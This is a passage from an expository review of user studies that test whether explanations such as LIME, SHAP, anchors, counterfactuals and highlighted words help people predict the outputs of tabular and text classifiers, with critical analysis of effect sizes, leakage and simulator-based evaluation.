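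Having seen a weight is useful only if it carries over to the next record. It carries over exactly when the model is additive, which means that it computes a score with a separate term for each feature:

score = b + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

In a model whose features don't interact, changing "never married" to "married" adds the same amount to everyone's score, whatever their age or job. Interactions make this amount vary from person to person. For example, the Widmark equation, a common formula for estimating blood alcohol, divides the alcohol a person has drunk by their body weight, so the same drink raises the level about twice as much in a 50-kilogram person as in a 100-kilogram person of the same sex. A reader who has learned only that more alcohol raises the level will still get the direction right for both. In text, interactions can change even the direction, since "not" makes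 "good" negative but "bad" more positive.

These properties also help people who see no explanations. Someone who reads 16 census records with the model's outputs may notice, without seeing a list of weights, that married people tend to get "over 50,000". Before they saw explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants were about eight points more accurate on census records than on reviews. Tables could therefore make a model easier to predict with or without explanations, which would leave explanations little to add.

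### Feature weights and house prices

An experiment on house prices compared explanations much like LIME's with no explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their model was a random forest that estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, which saw one of the following:

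- no explanation
- weights from SHAP, a widely used method for tabular data
- a point counterfactual, which describes one altered house that the model would value at 50,000 less
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single value

Like LIME, SHAP gives each feature a number. SHAP's numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output. For example, if a model's average estimate is 400,000 and it values a house at 450,000, the numbers might be +60,000 for the living area, +15,000 for the garden and −25,000 for the year of construction.

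For the first 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's estimate and, in some groups, an explanation. They then guessed the true price. For the next 20, they saw only the features and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. After each guess, they learned both figures, and the groups with explanations saw the explanation again.

None of the explanations clearly helped on the second set of houses, which was a forward simulation test. Röber and colleagues measured how far each guess was from the model's estimate and found no significant difference between the groups. Everyone in the three explanation groups had seen at least 20 explanations by the time they took this test.

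The experiment could have missed a modest gain. If the groups were about equal, each had 59 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's average errors vary). The task was also harder in one respect than predicting a census model's output. Predicting whether that model will choose "over 50,000" or "50,000 or less" may only require knowing which way a feature pushes the output. Most people already know that larger houses cost more, so an explanation of a price has to teach them how much each feature matters.

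Röber and colleagues nevertheless write that interval counterfactuals clearly improved understanding of the model. They base this on the first set of houses, where people who saw intervals guessed the true price significantly more accurately than people who saw no explanation. But the model's estimate was on the screen, so participants could have improved by staying closer to it. People in the interval group were also more willing to let the model answer for them later in the experiment, which fits this reading. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of explanation.

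### Counterfactual explanations

The clearest gain from a counterfactual explanation comes from an experiment about drinking and driving in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022). The experiment showed 127 people the decisions of a simulated app that judges whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit. The app used the Widmark equation with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

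Participants predicted the app's decision for 40 people. After each prediction they learned the actual decision, and what else they saw depended on their group:

- The counterfactual group read, for example, that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit.
- The causal group saw "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units".
- The control group saw only "John is over the limit".

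Participants then predicted decisions for another 40 people, without feedback or explanations. Nobody could copy an answer from an explanation, because any explanation came after the prediction. Half of the people in each set were over the limit, so chance accuracy was 50%.

Over all 80 predictions, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. The counterfactual group's gain over the control group was 4.6 percentage points, or between three and four more correct answers out of 80. The 95% confidence interval for this gain, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Warren and colleagues report, runs from about 1 to 8 points. The causal group's score did not differ significantly from either of the others.

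This is stronger evidence than the LIME result in some ways. About 40 people saw each kind of explanation, and the control group received the same practice and the same information about the app's decisions. The gain did not differ detectably between the two sets of predictions, so there is no sign that it disappeared once the explanations stopped.

In at least the first 40 predictions, participants could answer "don't know", which presumably counted as wrong because accuracy was the share of correct answers. If counterfactual explanations made people more willing to guess, some of the gain would come from extra guesses rather than better knowledge of the app.

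The app was also much simpler than a trained classifier. It followed a known formula, and Warren and colleagues chose only cases in which changing a single feature would reverse the decision, so each explanation could be one short sentence. Hase and Bansal's decision-boundary explanations sometimes involved several edits, and readers had to work out how these combined.

Participants were more accurate when a question directed them to gender or stomach fullness, which have two possible values each, than when it directed them to features with many values, such as body weight (36 values in the materials) and duration (60). Accuracy also rose between the first and second sets of predictions for the two-valued features, but not for units, weight or duration.

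This supports the idea that people learn more easily from values that recur. But the kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how much people improved, which suggests that they improved by repeatedly seeing the app's decisions. Recurring values may make tables easier to learn from without making explanations more useful.

Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports this experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 people. Warren concludes from all three that counterfactual explanations improve people's understanding of AI decisions and are slightly better than causal ones. Röber and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant gain in prediction from either kind of counterfactual.

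Röber and colleagues describe another experiment on tabular data, by Lucic and colleagues, in which the explanations gave ranges of feature values to account for large errors in a model's predictions. Participants averaged about 81% on the tasks, but there was no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to that score.

A single counterfactual shows only one way to change the model's output, so showing several might help more. Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, found that people scored higher on objective understanding with several counterfactual examples than with one. But objective understanding can include more than predicting outputs, and the result does not show how either display compares with no explanation.

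### What people already know

The advantage of tables may also depend on what the features mean to the reader. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) tested this by labelling the same problem in two ways. Some of the 177 participants used a version of the alcohol app, and others used an app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle, based on features such as its pH and exposure duration. The cases had the same values and logic in both apps, so a person who drank 8 units in one corresponded to a chemical with a pH of 8 in the other.

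All participants studied 16 cases with the app's decisions and explanations, then predicted its decisions for 16 new cases. Their accuracy was 66% for the alcohol app and 56% for the chemical app. Since only the labels differed, the ten-point gap must come mostly from what participants already believed about alcohol. This gap is about twice the gain that Warren and colleagues measured for counterfactual explanations.

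The chemical app gives a rough idea of how much people can learn from a few explained cases when they have little other information. After 16 decisions with explanations, participants were only six points above chance, so even if they had known nothing about chemical safety beforehand, the decisions and explanations together would have added only six points. The cases were hard, because Celar and Byrne chose people whose blood alcohol was close to the limit, and the explanations were vague. Participants read that somebody would have been under the limit if she had drunk "fewer" units, but not how many fewer.

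In a further experiment, with 184 people, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision the apps made. The alcohol app now approved people who should not drive, and its explanations were equally wrong. People predicted the reversed alcohol app less accurately than the reversed chemical app, because their beliefs about alcohol misled them even after they had seen 16 examples of its odd behaviour. Prior knowledge helps people predict a model that behaves sensibly but makes them worse at predicting one that doesn't, so explanations may not reveal to them that a model is unusual.

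The alcohol studies had no equivalent of Hase and Bansal's balanced test sets, which limit the effect of general knowledge, so a person with a good sense of the legal limit could predict the app's decisions without having learned anything about it. Warren and colleagues' control group makes up for this, since its members presumably had much the same general knowledge as the other participants. Celar and Byrne had no such group, and their 66% cannot be compared with Warren and colleagues' 59.0% for unexplained decisions because the cases and answer options differed.

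### The wording of an explanation

Celar and Byrne were mainly interested in wording. Half of the participants read counterfactual sentences, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol". The other half read causal sentences about the same features, for example that Zoe was under the limit "because she drank few units of alcohol". The wording made no significant difference to how well people predicted either app.

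The wording did make a difference in a second experiment, where 173 people imagined that each new case described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. This advantage came from cases where the app answered "under the limit" or "safe". When it gave the opposite answer, people did better after causal explanations. In both situations, people did better with the wording that mentioned the dangerous outcome.

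The result may have little to do with counterfactuals themselves, and it varied between cases. Of the 16 cases, eight favoured the counterfactual wording and six the causal wording by more than five points. The task also mixed participants' knowledge of the app with their attitudes to risk, even though Celar and Byrne excluded those with the strongest views.

Röber and colleagues varied the presentation more widely, showing explanations as sentences, tables or pictures. Accounting for the format did not change their main result for the interval group. Wording and layout may still matter for particular explanations, but these experiments provide little evidence that better wording would make an ineffective explanation useful.

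### Rules, examples and rule length

The evidence on rules is mixed outside the Anchors study. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), a simulated app advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants saw a rule that distinguished the advice from an alternative, others saw contrasting examples, and a control group saw neither. According to Warren and colleagues, participants who saw rules were better at identifying the feature that had decided the advice. But neither rules nor examples improved participants' predictions of what the app would advise. Röber and colleagues also count the experiment among those that found no objective improvement, although Celar and Byrne cite it as evidence that counterfactual explanations can help.

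People easily confuse knowing which feature decided the advice with being able to predict the advice. Suppose an app recommends a lower dose because the user plans to exercise. A participant who has read the rule can name exercise as the reason. To predict the advice for another user, she also has to know how much exercise is needed to lower the dose and whether a large meal would outweigh the exercise.

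Lage and colleagues (2019) found that the length of rules affects people's speed more than their accuracy. Warren and colleagues report that participants in this study used sets of rules describing a system to predict its recommendations with high accuracy. When the rules became more complex, people took longer and found the task harder, but their accuracy hardly changed.

If this also holds for anchors, a reader with enough time could correctly apply even the nine-condition anchor for the married high-school graduate. Remembering nine conditions for a forward simulation test would be harder.

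Lage and colleagues also asked participants whether a recommendation would change if one of the inputs changed. People answered these questions more slowly and less accurately than they predicted recommendations directly. They had rules for the whole system, so they could work out any output, but the counterfactual question required them to apply the rules to two versions of the input and compare the results. Local explanations may still help most in counterfactual simulation, because the edited input is close to the case that the explanation covers.

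### Seeing the whole formula

For comparison, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants exactly how a model calculated apartment prices. The two-feature model used the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Its formula, a sum in which each bathroom added $350,000, stayed on the screen while people predicted the output. A participant could get the right answer with a little arithmetic, without working out whether an explanation still applied.

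In the first experiment, 998 people each worked with one of the models. Those who saw the two-feature formula predicted its output with smaller errors than the other three groups taken together. The difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic. In the second experiment, which used lower prices and had 598 people in the same four groups, it was about one standard deviation. Effects of this size would have been hard to miss in the house-price experiment of Röber and colleagues.

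People who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than every other group, including those who saw no formula. This is striking because they could have ignored the six additional features and still been right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave both models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and chose typical apartments for which the models' rounded predictions agreed. The extra numbers seem to have overwhelmed people, who had no way of knowing that they could leave them out.

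A short list of weights may therefore be better than a complete one, which supports LIME's practice of limiting the number of features. But the large gain from the two-feature formula does not show that LIME would help as much, because that formula was the model itself and applied to every apartment.

### How large the gain is

The table below lists these results alongside the earlier ones on tabular data. A point is a percentage point of accuracy. The figures for Ribeiro and colleagues are converted, with each "I don't know" treated as a coin toss.

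| Form of explanation | Results that suggest a gain | Results that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | LIME: +11 points (Hase and Bansal), about +10 (Ribeiro and colleagues) | SHAP: no significant difference (Röber and colleagues) |
| If-then rules | Anchors: +5, not significant (Hase and Bansal), about +7 (Ribeiro and colleagues) | No improvement (van der Waa and colleagues) |
| Counterfactual or decision boundary | +4.6 (Warren and colleagues), +5, not significant (Hase and Bansal) | No significant difference for points or intervals (Röber and colleagues) |
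| Whole two-feature formula | Errors smaller by about 0.9 and 1.0 standard deviations (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | |

Together, the studies suggest that a small gain on tabular data is more likely than no gain. The best-supported estimate for a local explanation is a gain of about 5 points, for a counterfactual explanation that changes one feature in a familiar setting. Hase and Bansal's estimate for decision-boundary explanations on census records is similar, at 5.27 points, but their interval included no gain. The evidence is still narrow, because it relies heavily on a single simulated app and the alcohol experiments come from researchers who often work together.

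The larger gain for LIME remains unconfirmed. The two results that support it come from small groups, and the one from Ribeiro and colleagues is inconsistent between models. The SHAP experiment was larger and found no clear benefit, but it tested SHAP instead of LIME and had people predict prices instead of classes, so it does not contradict a gain on census records. A true gain of around 5 points for LIME would be compatible with all three studies, and would mean that Hase and Bansal's estimate was about double the true value. The evidence for a gain from rules is weaker than the evidence for LIME.

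A direct test could be fairly small, with about 40 people given LIME explanations and 40 without them. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain if each person made around 80 predictions and the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 8 points, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Both groups would have to see the same census records and outputs, and the test records would have to include equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal's did.

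## Why a text model's output is hard to predict from highlighted words

None of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped people predict the output of Hase and Bansal's review model. Hase and Bansal discuss two items from their counterfactual test in detail, one where explanations seemed to help and one where they did not.

### A success and a failure

In the first item, the model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. It also classified the edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", as positive. Among people given LIME or prototype explanations, three of six answers were right before they saw the explanation and five of six were right afterwards.

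LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which added up to 1.04 with the baseline. The largest negative weight was −0.23, for "sucks". The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with the similar word "bothers", so a reader had good reason to expect the same output. The prototype explanation also supported that prediction, because the two words it marked as important, "but" and "funny", were still there.

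In the second item, the model also classified the original sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. It classified the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After people saw the explanations, 7 of their 13 answers were right, about as many as random guessing would produce. No explanation method improved accuracy over the first round.

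| Method | Explanation of the original review | Difficulty for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | The single word "bittersweet" | The edit removed this word, so the rule no longer applies |
| LIME | Five words with weights smaller than 0.04 in size, and a baseline of 0.91 | The total stays far above 0.5 whichever of the words are missing |
| Decision boundary | "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events" gets a negative output | Two of the same words change, but the replacements are different |
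| Prototype | A review that praises a director for working around the "sappier elements" of his screenplay | No words are marked as important, so the reader cannot tell what the two reviews have in common |

The anchor gave readers no basis for a prediction. LIME's five words included all three that the edit replaced ("bittersweet", "rich" and "human"), but LIME's total without them is still at least 0.83, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly predict "positive".

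LIME's weights favoured "no change" in both items, which happened to be right for the first and wrong for the second. The improvement on the first item is therefore weak evidence that people had learned what the model responds to, especially as the improvement was only two answers.

### Words that the explanation never covered

Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to find the words on which the positive output depended. The weights could also have been accurate but still misleading, because LIME makes its copies of a text only by deleting words. Suppose the model labels most short sentences about films "positive", but the word "devoid" makes a "negative" label much more likely. No copy of the original review contains "devoid", so LIME's formula could match the model on all 5,000 copies and still give the wrong output for the edited review.

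Anchors can have the same limitation when it replaces words with a placeholder. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that, for a model that scores a text by its word frequencies, this has the same effect as deleting the words. With these settings, neither method tests how the model responds to a new word, but a reader predicting the output for another review will often encounter new words.

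An anchor's conditions are also less likely to hold for a new text than for a new row in a table. "Never married" applies to many people, but "bittersweet" applies only to reviews that contain that exact word. The model may well treat "poignant" much like "bittersweet", but the reader has to guess whether it does.

Even a participant who has memorised LIME's weights for 80 words may often be unable to use them. If each word appears in one review in 200, independently of the others, about two thirds of new reviews contain none of the 80.

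LIME also selects common words. Readers will see these again, unlike most rare words, but their effects are more likely to depend on the words around them. In the review about teenage boys, "best" had a weight of 0.10 where it was part of "doing what they do best", which describes the boys, not the film. A reader who applied that weight to "the best film of the year" would probably underestimate the word's effect, and in "best avoided" they would get its direction wrong.

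### Unnatural edits

The model's output on the edited reviews is also hard to predict because they contain phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events". Words with similar embeddings tend to occur in similar contexts, but they can differ in meaning or fail to fit the sentence, so a participant's knowledge of English may be a poor guide to the model's output.

The way Hase and Bansal's program chose its edits made the task even harder. It drew 10,000 edited versions of each review and picked one at random from those with the required output, so that half of the test items would have a changed output. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 edits to a review reverse the output. A reader who understands that the model's output almost never changes near that review will answer "no change". That answer will be wrong if the test item required a changed output, because the program then picked from those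 200 edits.

Arora and colleagues had people predict a model's outputs for ordinary hotel reviews, and explanations made no clear difference there either. So unnatural text cannot be the whole reason explanations failed to help.

### Highlights on the text being tested

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, obtained much higher scores. Workers recruited through CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks, saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed a neural network's output. One network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and another classified newsgroup posts as coming from a group about Christianity or one about atheism. The workers made 8,100 guesses about reviews and 7,200 about posts.

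The highlighted words came from LIME, word omission, saliency or a random selection. Word omission deletes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls. Saliency uses the network's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to each word.

| Source of the highlighted words | Movie reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 52.2% | 61.6% |
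| LIME with 500 copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Saliency | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The 33-point gain that Nguyen found for LIME on movie reviews is far larger than any gain Hase and Bansal found. Nguyen's workers saw the words that supported the output they had to guess, and this leakage is the main difference between the studies.

One of Nguyen's examples is a negative review of a Steve Martin film that begins by praising the actor. The network classified it as positive, and the highlighted words include "funniest" and "hilarious". A worker can guess "positive" by noticing that the highlighted words are favourable, without knowing how the network weighs them against the rest of the review. She may be no better at predicting its output for the next review.

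The results for the network's mistakes fit this account. When the network had misclassified a movie review, workers with LIME highlights (5,000 copies) still guessed its output correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 45% for workers with random highlights. Both figures are averages of the results Nguyen reports for each type of error and number of words. Workers could tell from the highlights that the network had made a mistake, which is useful, but people who use a model can normally see its output anyway.

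The random highlights are also a low baseline. Workers who saw them guessed "positive" for about 64% of the positive reviews and 51% of the negative ones, so they can hardly have paid much attention to the reviews. They earned three cents per guess, and many may have looked only at the highlighted words. Someone who ignored the highlights and judged every review correctly would have matched the network's output 62% of the time, 10 points better than the workers with random highlights. For newsgroup posts, judging every text correctly would have matched the output 69% of the time, only 7 points below the result for LIME with 5,000 copies. A group that saw the texts without highlights would have been a fairer comparison.

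Nguyen also tested what happens when some of the highlighted words are wrong. With ten saliency words, workers guessed the network's output for about 86% of movie reviews. Accuracy fell to about 80% when random words replaced two of the ten, and to about 65% when they replaced eight. Workers shown ten random words scored only 53%, so better highlights did help people predict the output, and even two saliency words among ten gave some help.

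### Accurate highlights that mislead

Nguyen's workers mispredicted many outputs even when they could see the explanation, and some of these mistakes had little to do with whether the highlights were accurate. The network classified one negative movie review as positive, and the highlighted words included "unhappy", "hair", "quentin" and "clint". It had learned from its training data to associate the two names with positive reviews. Most workers guessed "negative", since a reader can't tell from the names alone which class they support.

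In another case, the network confidently assigned an e-mail from the atheism newsgroup to the Christianity newsgroup. The highlighted words, which included "thank", "discussions", "question" and "seminary", are all more common in the Christianity newsgroup, but few of them apart from "seminary" would suggest religion to an ordinary reader. Workers guessed "atheism" because the text made it clear where the e-mail came from.

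These highlights show which words influenced the output but not what the model has learned about them. Nguyen suggests also highlighting the words that count against the output, or showing how often each word occurs in the two classes. The frequencies would help most with words like "clint", because readers could see which class the name supports instead of guessing from its meaning.

The number of words that carry the evidence also matters. Nguyen deleted words from each text in order of importance until the network's output changed. For movie reviews, this took 6% to 7% of the words with the better methods. For newsgroup posts, it took 22% to 27%, which suggests that the evidence in a post is spread over many more words. Ten or twenty highlights may therefore cover only a small part of that evidence, and workers were less accurate on the posts than on the reviews.

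Highlights that were more accurate by a deletion test were only moderately better at helping people predict the model's output. The test measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell as the ten most important words were removed. The rank correlation between this drop and the share of workers who guessed correctly was never higher than 0.37. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts it was −0.16, so posts with more accurate highlights were slightly harder to predict.

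### Local highlights and a global word list

In the hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues, participants guessed each output before seeing any highlights, so the highlights could not reveal it. They then had up to three minutes to make edits that preserved the guest's experience. They could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent a complaint about rude staff.

The editing results show how much an explanation still helped after it was removed. The table gives the results for BERT, and the "linear imitation" is the simple model trained to copy BERT.

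| What participants saw during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Outputs reversed, training reviews | Outputs reversed, test reviews without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

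Integrated gradients helped people reverse BERT's output while the highlights were visible, but most of that advantage disappeared on the test reviews. People could use the highlights to edit a review but learned little from them that applied to other reviews.

LIME did not help even while it was visible, although participants paid attention to its highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted 20% of words in 67% of cases, more often than with any other explanation. But their edits to those words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation. This may be because many of the copies LIME uses to calculate its weights are missing a lot of words, so the weights describe how BERT responds to badly damaged texts, whereas participants changed only a few words.

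To build the linear imitation, Arora and colleagues collected about 13,700 additional hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, recorded BERT's output for each, and trained a linear model to predict those outputs. They didn't need to know which reviews were fake. The linear model's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of the reviews. It gives each word one weight that applies to every review, while LIME calculates new weights for each review.

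The groups that saw only highlights had the same display and differed only in where the weights came from. People who had trained with the imitation's highlights reversed 21.3% of BERT's outputs on the test reviews (95% interval 15.7% to 27.4%). The interval for LIME was lower and did not overlap, at 4.4% to 11.3%. In this test, a rough description of BERT's behaviour across all reviews helped people more than explanations of individual outputs.

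However, fixed weights were not enough by themselves. Participants who worked with the logistic regression saw its actual weights, which are also the same for every review. During training they reversed 36.7% of the model's outputs, compared with 8.2% in the control group, but on the test reviews they reversed only 16.0%, compared with 15.0%. The imitation's highlights for BERT also fell just short of a clear advantage over no explanation. The estimated gain was 7.3 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 15.4.

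Adding the list of the most influential words for each class to the highlights gave the clearest gain, an estimated 18.7 points over no explanation (interval 10.8 to 26.6). Highlights can only mark words already in the review, but people can also use the list to find words to add. About 18% of the words participants added to the test reviews came from the list. Arora and colleagues did not test the list without the highlights, so it may work just as well alone.

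None of this made people better at predicting BERT's output. A person can push the model in one direction by knowing only a few words that matter, but to predict its output, they have to judge how all the evidence in the review adds up, including the words they know nothing about. Someone who has learned that "my" and "family" count towards "fake" knows to remove them to push the model away from that label, but still can't tell whether the model will label a review containing them as fake.

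The accuracy figures may also understate what people had learned by the end, because they cover all 30 reviews, including the first few, when participants had seen hardly any explanations. But if explanations had helped a lot on the later reviews, they would have raised the average, and the scores with and without explanations were very close.

### Recent studies with people

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have asked people to predict a text classifier's outputs. Experiments with people are hard to run at scale, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes how researchers have begun to use language models instead of people. *ConSim* and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* both do this.

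Some researchers still test people, but often with data other than text. *Rules or Weights?* uses tables of data about mushrooms and wines. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict how a simulated AI classifies time series. The highlights they saw varied in how closely they matched the section that was actually relevant.

The clearest recent example with text is *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, which tested 24 people on beer reviews and news articles. Its explanations group parts of a text under concepts, such as "unpleasant taste", and show how much each concept contributes to the output. With the paper's new method, people correctly predicted 98.3% of the outputs for beer reviews and 86.7% for news articles, compared with 80.8% and 70.8% without explanations.

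As in Nguyen's study, participants saw the explanation of the output they were predicting. The models were right on at most 90% of the chosen texts, so participants could reach 98.3% on the beer reviews only by recognising some of the model's mistakes from the explanations. The explanations therefore conveyed the output clearly, but the study did not test whether people could predict the output for a review without an explanation.

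*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses a test closer to Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, but with question answering instead of classification. Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer an edited version. They then predicted again after seeing GPT-4's written explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, but the study had no control group that repeated the task without explanations.

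The written explanations helped most when they included a criterion that also applied to the edited question, and much less when the edit changed a condition they did not cover. In one case, GPT-4's explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align". The edited question changed the conditions, and the participant wrote that she could not tell whether the answer would change.

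## Whether the fault lies in the explanation, the reader or the test

The participant who could not tell whether GPT-4 would change its answer about the Boeing 737 lacked the information she needed, because the edit changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. In other cases the information is there but the reader fails to use it. Some students in Hase and Bansal's study, for instance, said they struggled to remember the examples. The test can also cause a low score, for instance if it includes inputs that the explanation was never meant to describe.

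When people predict poorly, the cause could be the explanation, the reader or the test. To separate these causes, researchers have replaced people with simulators, programs that receive an explanation and predict what the model will do. If a simulator predicts much better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains something useful, and people who gain nothing from it have probably failed to use it. If the simulator gains nothing either, the explanation may lack useful information. Both inferences assume that the simulator and the people were given the same test, but the tests often differed.

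### Programs trained on census records

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small neural networks to replace Hase and Bansal's participants on the Adult data. Ribeiro and colleagues had told their simulated readers how to use an explanation, but these networks had to learn this from examples. In training, a network received census records, with or without explanations, and the outputs of the model it had to predict. Chen and colleagues then tested it on 250 new records and averaged its accuracy over three runs. The last column of the table gives the human results from Hase and Bansal's study.

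| Information about each record | 16 training records | 32 | 100 | 1,000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record and full LIME display | 94.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Record and LIME weights only | 86.3% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 96.3% | |
| Record and anchor | 89.2% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Record only | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The programs' results seem to confirm the human results. The programs did best with LIME, second best with Anchors and worst with no explanation, however many records they trained on. With 1,000 training records, LIME added 11.3 points and Anchors 5.0, almost exactly what Hase and Bansal estimated for people.

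Chen and colleagues conclude that their programs reproduce the trend in the human study. But three conditions would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and Hase and Bansal's data do not establish that LIME helps people more than Anchors does. The test for the programs was also very different from the one for people, so the close match in the gains is probably a coincidence.

The main difference is that the programs were given an explanation of the same record they were tested on. The LIME display includes the formula's estimate of the model's output, so a program only had to learn to check whether one number was above 0.5.

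Chen and colleagues noticed the estimate in the display and also trained programs on LIME's weights alone. With 16 training records, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.3%. The 86.3% is 4 points above the result without an explanation, but its standard error is 5.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Anchors now led with 16, 32 and 100 training records, and LIME led only with 1,000. LIME's lead in the smaller training sets therefore came from the parts of the display that nearly state the answer.

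The weights still reveal a good deal, because a program can add them up to approximate the estimate. An anchor reveals less, because the programs received its conditions but not the output it guarantees. They had to learn, for example, that "never married" usually goes with "50,000 or less".

The human figures are averages over forward and counterfactual simulation. In both tests, people predicted the model's output for a record without seeing an explanation for that record.

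Accuracy without explanations is not comparable either. Chen and colleagues describe sampling records from the data and do not mention balancing them. About 76% of the true labels are "50,000 or less", so if the model's outputs divide in roughly the same proportions, a program that always gives that answer would score about 76%, compared with 50% in Hase and Bansal's balanced test. The programs' 82.3% may therefore reflect less knowledge of the model than people's 70.7%. The programs also went through their training records 350 times, and they predicted a model that Chen and colleagues had trained themselves.

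In the experiment, LIME's estimates were on the right side of 0.5 for essentially every record tested. That is a useful check on LIME's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether an explanation of one record helps people predict the model's output for the next.

### A test that people and programs both took

Chen and colleagues made a much fairer comparison in a second task, with 80 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and decided whether the price would rise if the item were longer. Each item's price came from a different model trained on artificial data, so nobody could succeed by memorising how one model behaved. Twenty people saw LIME weights for the two measurements, 20 saw SHAP values, 20 saw the terms of an additive model and 20 saw no explanation. Everyone practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered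 15 more without it.

With LIME weights, programs trained on 16 items were right 94.5% of the time and people 69.4%. With SHAP values, the programs scored 52.5% and people 41.4%, no better than without an explanation (55.6% and 48.6%). The additive model's terms did not help either group.

Comparing the two groups shows where the fault lay in this case. The SHAP values may have been entirely accurate, but they lacked the information that the question required. Suppose a model gives its highest prices to items about 120 centimetres long. A 125-centimetre table is close to that, so its length raises its price and gets a positive SHAP value, even though the model would give a longer table a lower price. LIME's weight describes how the price changes with length near the item, which is what participants had to predict.

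The LIME weights contained the information, so the 25-point gap between programs and people must come mostly from the readers. People's scores varied far more with LIME than in the other groups, with a standard deviation of 28 points compared with 13 without an explanation. Chen and colleagues believe that many participants worked out how to use the weights and others never did. Instructions can also affect how people interpret the weights. In a pilot study with a fuller description of the numbers, many participants took a positive number to mean that a longer item would cost more, which is a reading that works for LIME but not for SHAP.

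The methods ranked in the opposite order on another task, in which people and programs judged from plots of 1,000 explanations whether a model's training data contained a particular error in the ages. Programs were right every time with SHAP and 75.9% of the time with LIME. People were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME. A method's explanations can contain the information needed to answer one question and much less of what is needed for another, so no single prediction test can show how informative LIME is in general.

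The result also depends on which program is used as the simulator and how many examples it is trained on. Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network in the furniture task with LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence. With LIME, LightGBM scored 48% after training on 16 items and 99.6% after training on 64. A researcher who had tried only LightGBM with 16 items would have concluded that LIME's weights were useless for the task, although people who had practised on 15 items used them with some success. A simulator's failure is therefore weaker evidence than its success, because a different program, or the same one with more examples, might have found the information.

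### Correcting for leakage

Programs exploit leakage especially well because they use any pattern that gives away the output. One response is to measure how much of the gain comes from leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this for explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences.

Their simulator predicts the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it gets an item right from the explanation alone, that item counts as leaking. The researchers then work out the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items, where the gain is the simulator's accuracy with input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input only. The final score gives both groups equal weight:

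adjusted gain = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

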